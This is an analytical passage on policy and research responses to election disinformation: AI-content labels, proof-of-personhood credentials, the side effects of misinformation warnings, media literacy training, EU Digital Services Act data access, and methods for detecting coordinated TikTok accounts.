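These rules reach the companies that make popular AI tools, and the marks on their output could help platforms find fakes. The rules do less about a foreign operator who runs an open model on their own computer and removes the marks. A simple script that reposts a slogan every two minutes probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

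Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. In one experiment, 877 Germans looked at twelve Instagram-style posts, six of them with images that AI had made or altered. Some participants saw those six images labelled "AI-generated" or "Misleading". With either label, belief that the pictured events had happened fell by about 0.27 standard deviations. But participants who saw labels also found the unlabelled images more authentic, by about a fifth of that amount.

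That side effect matters when a platform misses most fakes. If each labelled fake loses five units of belief and each unlabelled fake gains one, labels lower the average belief in fakes only when the platform labels more than one in six of them. The true threshold may be lower, because people who rarely see labels probably infer less from a missing one.

Labeling AI-generated text can also hurt honest users of automation. In several experiments, people rated the same text as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI. If an election office labels its automatic notices about polling stations, voters could therefore trust them less, while trolls who write their own posts would not be labeled.

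Labels that show an account's location do not depend on the operator's honesty. X began showing the country or region where an account is based in November 2025, which can expose an account that poses as an American voter but posts from abroad. Operators can get around these labels by using computers in other countries, as the attackers did in 2011. The labels can also make people who travel or hide their location for safety look like foreign agents.

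### Proof that a person owns the account

Proof of personhood lets someone show a website that they are a unique human being, ideally without showing who they are. In the designs that protect privacy best, an issuer such as a government office checks each person once and gives them one credential. When they join a platform, software on their phone uses the credential to create a pseudonym that stays the same on that platform and differs on every other. The platform learns that the person is real and has no other account there, but not their name. Platforms cannot track someone across sites by comparing pseudonyms.

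Requiring each account to belong to a verified, distinct person would make flooding and fake popularity harder, because one operator could no longer easily own thousands of accounts. Detection errors would also matter less, since the platform would no longer have to guess from behaviour whether a person is present.

Operators could still rent credentials from people who need the money. If each credential cost five euros, repeating the 2011 attack with 25,860 accounts would cost about 129,000 euros, enough to deter many operators but not a government. The dozen accounts that spread the bribe story about the county board candidate would cost 60 euros. The scheme would therefore protect national discussions better than local ones. It would not stop paid influencers, clickworkers or volunteers, who are real people, like many of those who promoted Georgescu in Romania.

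Any check that an account holder is a real person excludes some people, and someone has to decide who passes. Checks based on identity papers exclude people who have none and depend on governments, some of which want to identify their critics. The World project, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises instead. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting such data in Spain.

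Requiring a credential that limits each person to one account would put anonymous speech at risk even if the cryptography works. The issuer keeps a record of who holds a credential, and a badly designed system could let the issuer and a platform combine their records to identify a user. The limit would also end harmless uses of second accounts, such as a county employee criticising the board under another name. Mistaken bans would become much more serious, because a wrongly removed user could no longer open a new account and could return only by appeal.

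A milder version of a credential requirement would let anyone post but count only likes and follows from verified people in rankings. Anonymous critics could still post, but fewer people would see their posts.

### How warnings spill over onto true news

Warning people about fakes is cheap and doesn't involve removing anything. A good warning would make people better at telling true from false, but a bad one only makes them more likely to answer "false", so they reject more genuine reports as well as more fakes. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* explains why this can happen. People normally assume that what others tell them is true, so they judge true messages more accurately than false ones. Suspicion weakens that assumption, so they catch more lies but believe fewer true messages.

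An experiment in late 2022 measured both effects with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Except for a control group, each person saw two realistic Facebook posts containing a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false and three true statements on a four-point scale. The researchers tested a common form of each message and a revised form that they hoped would cause less doubt. The table shows how the American results differed from the control group's, in points on the scale.

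| Message | Belief in false statements | Doubt about true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that emphasises who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-check that emphasises the claim itself | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips on spotting biased news | no clear change | +0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| The same coverage, with a note that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | +0.13 |

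In the United States, only the two fact-checks clearly improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones. In Poland, most of the messages increased doubt about true statements, by 0.13 to 0.16 points, and ordinary news coverage of misinformation made people worse at telling true from false. None of the messages had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger. The revised messages did not reliably do better than the common ones, so the small differences between rows may be due to chance.

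Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much of what people read is false. If a one-point rise in belief in a false statement does as much harm as a one-point rise in doubt about a true one, the first kind of fact-check does more good than harm only when at least 23% of the statements someone reads are false. For the news coverage, the share has to be at least 33% with the note and 47% without it. Fake sources supplied about 1% of the political links in most American Twitter users' feeds in 2016. At that level, general warnings would do more harm than good. False content can easily exceed all three thresholds in a hashtag flooded with spam or in search results for an invented scandal. Warnings therefore make more sense where false content is common than as a message to everyone.

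This calculation assumes that both kinds of error matter equally, but a voter might reasonably think that believing an invented arrest is worse than slightly doubting a true report. All the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked the Americans again a week later. One message does little lasting harm or good, but if people hear warnings throughout a campaign, the effects may not have time to fade.

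Warnings about AI produce a similar pattern. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of 897 Canadian adults a video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. All participants then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Those who had seen the video had 16% higher odds than the control group of calling an item fake, whether it was real or fake, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. They were no better at telling genuine news from fake, and both groups' accuracy was close to chance.

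This experiment's evidence for extra doubt is weaker than its evidence for the lack of improvement. The main test treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one score per person for the tendency to answer "fake", the groups did not differ significantly. The effect of a second video, about using AI to make art, fell between the results for the other two groups and could also be due to chance.

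Softening warnings about false information does not clearly solve the problem. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer gave 1,105 Americans either an alarming warning or one that put the threat in the context of plentiful honest information. They found no direct overall effect on people's ability to tell true from false.

### Training that avoids general suspicion

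Some training seems to improve judgement. Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026), in *Brief and Effective*, found that media literacy tips helped a representative sample of Slovak adults tell real from fake news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. But results differ by subject and wording. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips made Americans more sceptical of accurate as well as inaccurate cancer news.

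Specific advice may work better than general warnings. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, tips on recognising AI-made images improved judgement more than general tips about false information. People who remembered more of the tips also did better. Such advice goes out of date as image generators stop making the errors it describes.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people about persuasion methods, which change relatively slowly. They analysed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages and grouped the methods into 13 types, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. They then taught these types to some of 749 American adults, with a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. The reminder is necessary because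 honest people also appeal to authority and emotion. Each participant rated the believability of 20 claims on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured how much higher the true claims were rated than the false ones.

The training increased that gap by 0.23 points compared with no training, which could be chance. For claims on topics that participants found unfamiliar, the gain was 0.42 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.80. This is promising for minor races, where most claims are unfamiliar, but the true benefit could be close to zero. There is stronger evidence that belief in true claims did not fall, since it averaged between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group.

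The experiment favoured the training in one way, because 13 of the 20 claims were false. Outside the experiment, people would apply the training mostly to true news, which might also use fear and borrowed authority. Two language models took the same test. Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at separating true from false when it received the 13 types without the reminder, because it began to doubt true claims. With the reminder, it became much better than before. GPT-4o-mini improved either way. The human participants did not lose belief in true claims even without the reminder, so the risk of doubting true news may be smaller in people.

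Fact-checks and training address belief in false claims, but they don't reduce the number of items a voter has to get through. Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024), in *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, distinguish debunking, which corrects a falsehood after people have seen it, from prebunking, which prepares them beforehand. Debunking also depends on someone writing the correction, and a fact-check of an invented story about a county candidate may never be written.

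Raising trust in reliable news avoids part of the trade-off, because it does not ask people to be suspicious. Tulin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, which suggests that most people already doubt true news too much. They also cite research in which tips that promoted reliable news improved judgement and raised trust in traditional media. Together with the two-week experiment in France and Germany, these findings make a fairly good case for shifting effort from alarming people about bad sources to helping them find good ones.

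Trust in outlets is useful only if people trust the right ones. The fake local papers that promoted candidates in 2026 would benefit from a general appeal to trust local news. An appeal that names outlets avoids this but favours those that are already known. Survey answers about trust may overstate the harm that warnings do to people who already have a reliable source. Campante, Durante and colleagues report in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* that in the German newspaper experiment, worry about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations and trust in news fell by 0.1, even though visits to the paper went up.

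### Duties on platforms in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act places the responsibility on platforms instead of bot operators. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which under Article 34 include harm to civic discourse and elections. They must consider how their recommendation systems, moderation and advertising contribute to these risks, and whether people manipulate the service with inauthentic accounts. The Commission's case against TikTok over the Romanian election is based on these duties.

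The advantage of this approach is that no one has to identify the person behind a bot. A regulator can ask whether a platform's trending list was easy to manipulate and what the company did about it. The drawback is that the law is vague, and *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) points out that it gives examples of systemic risks but does not clearly define them.

Article 40 of the same law lets approved outside researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed procedure has been in force since October 2025. A researcher applies to the national regulator in their own country or in the one where the platform is established. The regulator in the platform's country decides and, if it approves, sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request, and mediation may follow before it hands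 over the data.

According to Goanta and colleagues, this procedure requires researchers to specify the data they want and explain why they cannot get it elsewhere, even though they do not know what data the platform holds. The platform can refuse a request because it is vague, or deny having the data if the request is precise. Most applications will also end up in Ireland and the Netherlands, where most large platforms have their EU base, and this could overload the regulators there.

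To get around the standoff, Goanta and colleagues used TikTok's privacy policy, help pages and advertising rules to show which data the company must have. Researchers can cite these documents in their applications. The method cannot reveal data that TikTok collects but doesn't mention. The data-access rules also provide for platforms to publish inventories of their data, which would help if the inventories are detailed.

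### What outsiders can check on TikTok

Without that procedure, researchers mostly depend on TikTok's Research API, which lets approved researchers download public data. Goanta and colleagues compared what it offers with what a study of the Romanian election would need. The API provides no data on which videos TikTok recommended to whom, or on what its moderators removed or demoted. It returns at most 1,000 comments per video, described as the "top" comments without explaining what that means.

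The limit on comments is a particular problem in the Romanian case, because the fake accounts TikTok removed there had posted more comments than videos. On a video with 20,000 comments, researchers would see 1,000 of them and would not know how TikTok had chosen them. Users can also donate their viewing histories, but researchers would have to find the people who saw the campaign, and the histories mix recommended videos with videos that friends sent.

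Finding coordinated accounts is harder on TikTok than on Twitter, even with good data. On Twitter, researchers could look for accounts that repeatedly shared the same link or retweeted the same post. TikTok users seldom share links, and copying is normal there. Each way of reusing a video also leaves a different trace, as Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, so no single comparison catches every copy. If someone downloads a video and uploads it again, the sound stays the same but TikTok gives it a new identifier, and the description may change. A "stitch" keeps only part of the original before the user's own clip. An ordinary repost does not appear in the API's search results.

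Luceri and colleagues tested several ways of comparing accounts, using about 793,000 videos that 238,000 accounts posted about the US election in August and September 2024. For each behaviour, they linked accounts that acted alike and gave rare behaviours more weight than common ones. For example, two accounts that always use the same five hashtags in the same order probably share a source, whereas many unrelated accounts use the same popular election hashtag. They then kept only the accounts with the most and strongest links and examined them by hand.

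Searching for identical hashtag sequences turned up 68 accounts in August whose names all began with the same presidential candidate's name. They posted within five minutes of one another, their videos carried the same watermark, and more than a third of the videos used AI-generated voices. In September the same method turned up another group of 68, which placed political clips beside unrelated footage such as chocolate-making, possibly to hide the copying from TikTok's filters. Searching for shared web addresses revealed accounts that promoted a film about another candidate. Searching for synchronised posting also turned up sellers of merchandise for both parties, so coordination does not always have a political aim.

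Other comparisons failed. Accounts that replied to the same people or wrote similar comments were ordinary partisans. Comparing the words spoken in videos linked far too many accounts, because thousands of people use the same clips of rallies and debates. Wohlert and colleagues had considered sound one of the most promising clues because it survives most kinds of copying, but they warned that popular audio tracks appear in unrelated videos. They applied their method to 24,463 German videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European election. They found different groups of accounts with different clues, such as images, speech and hashtags, so a study that uses only one clue will miss some of them.

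Neither team could confirm who ran the accounts. The 68 accounts with a candidate's name might belong to one operator posing as a crowd, or to a fan club that openly shares material. Luceri and colleagues treated automatically generated usernames in the September group as a sign that the accounts were fake, although on Twitter such names were almost as common among ordinary accounts as among suspected ones. The researchers used strict thresholds to avoid accusing real people, so they probably missed other groups.

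TikTok could settle many of these questions with records that outsiders lack, such as which devices and internet connections the accounts shared. It could also show how many real voters watched the videos. Researchers can request such records under the Digital Services Act only to study risks in the EU, so the law gives them no direct way to check the American accounts.
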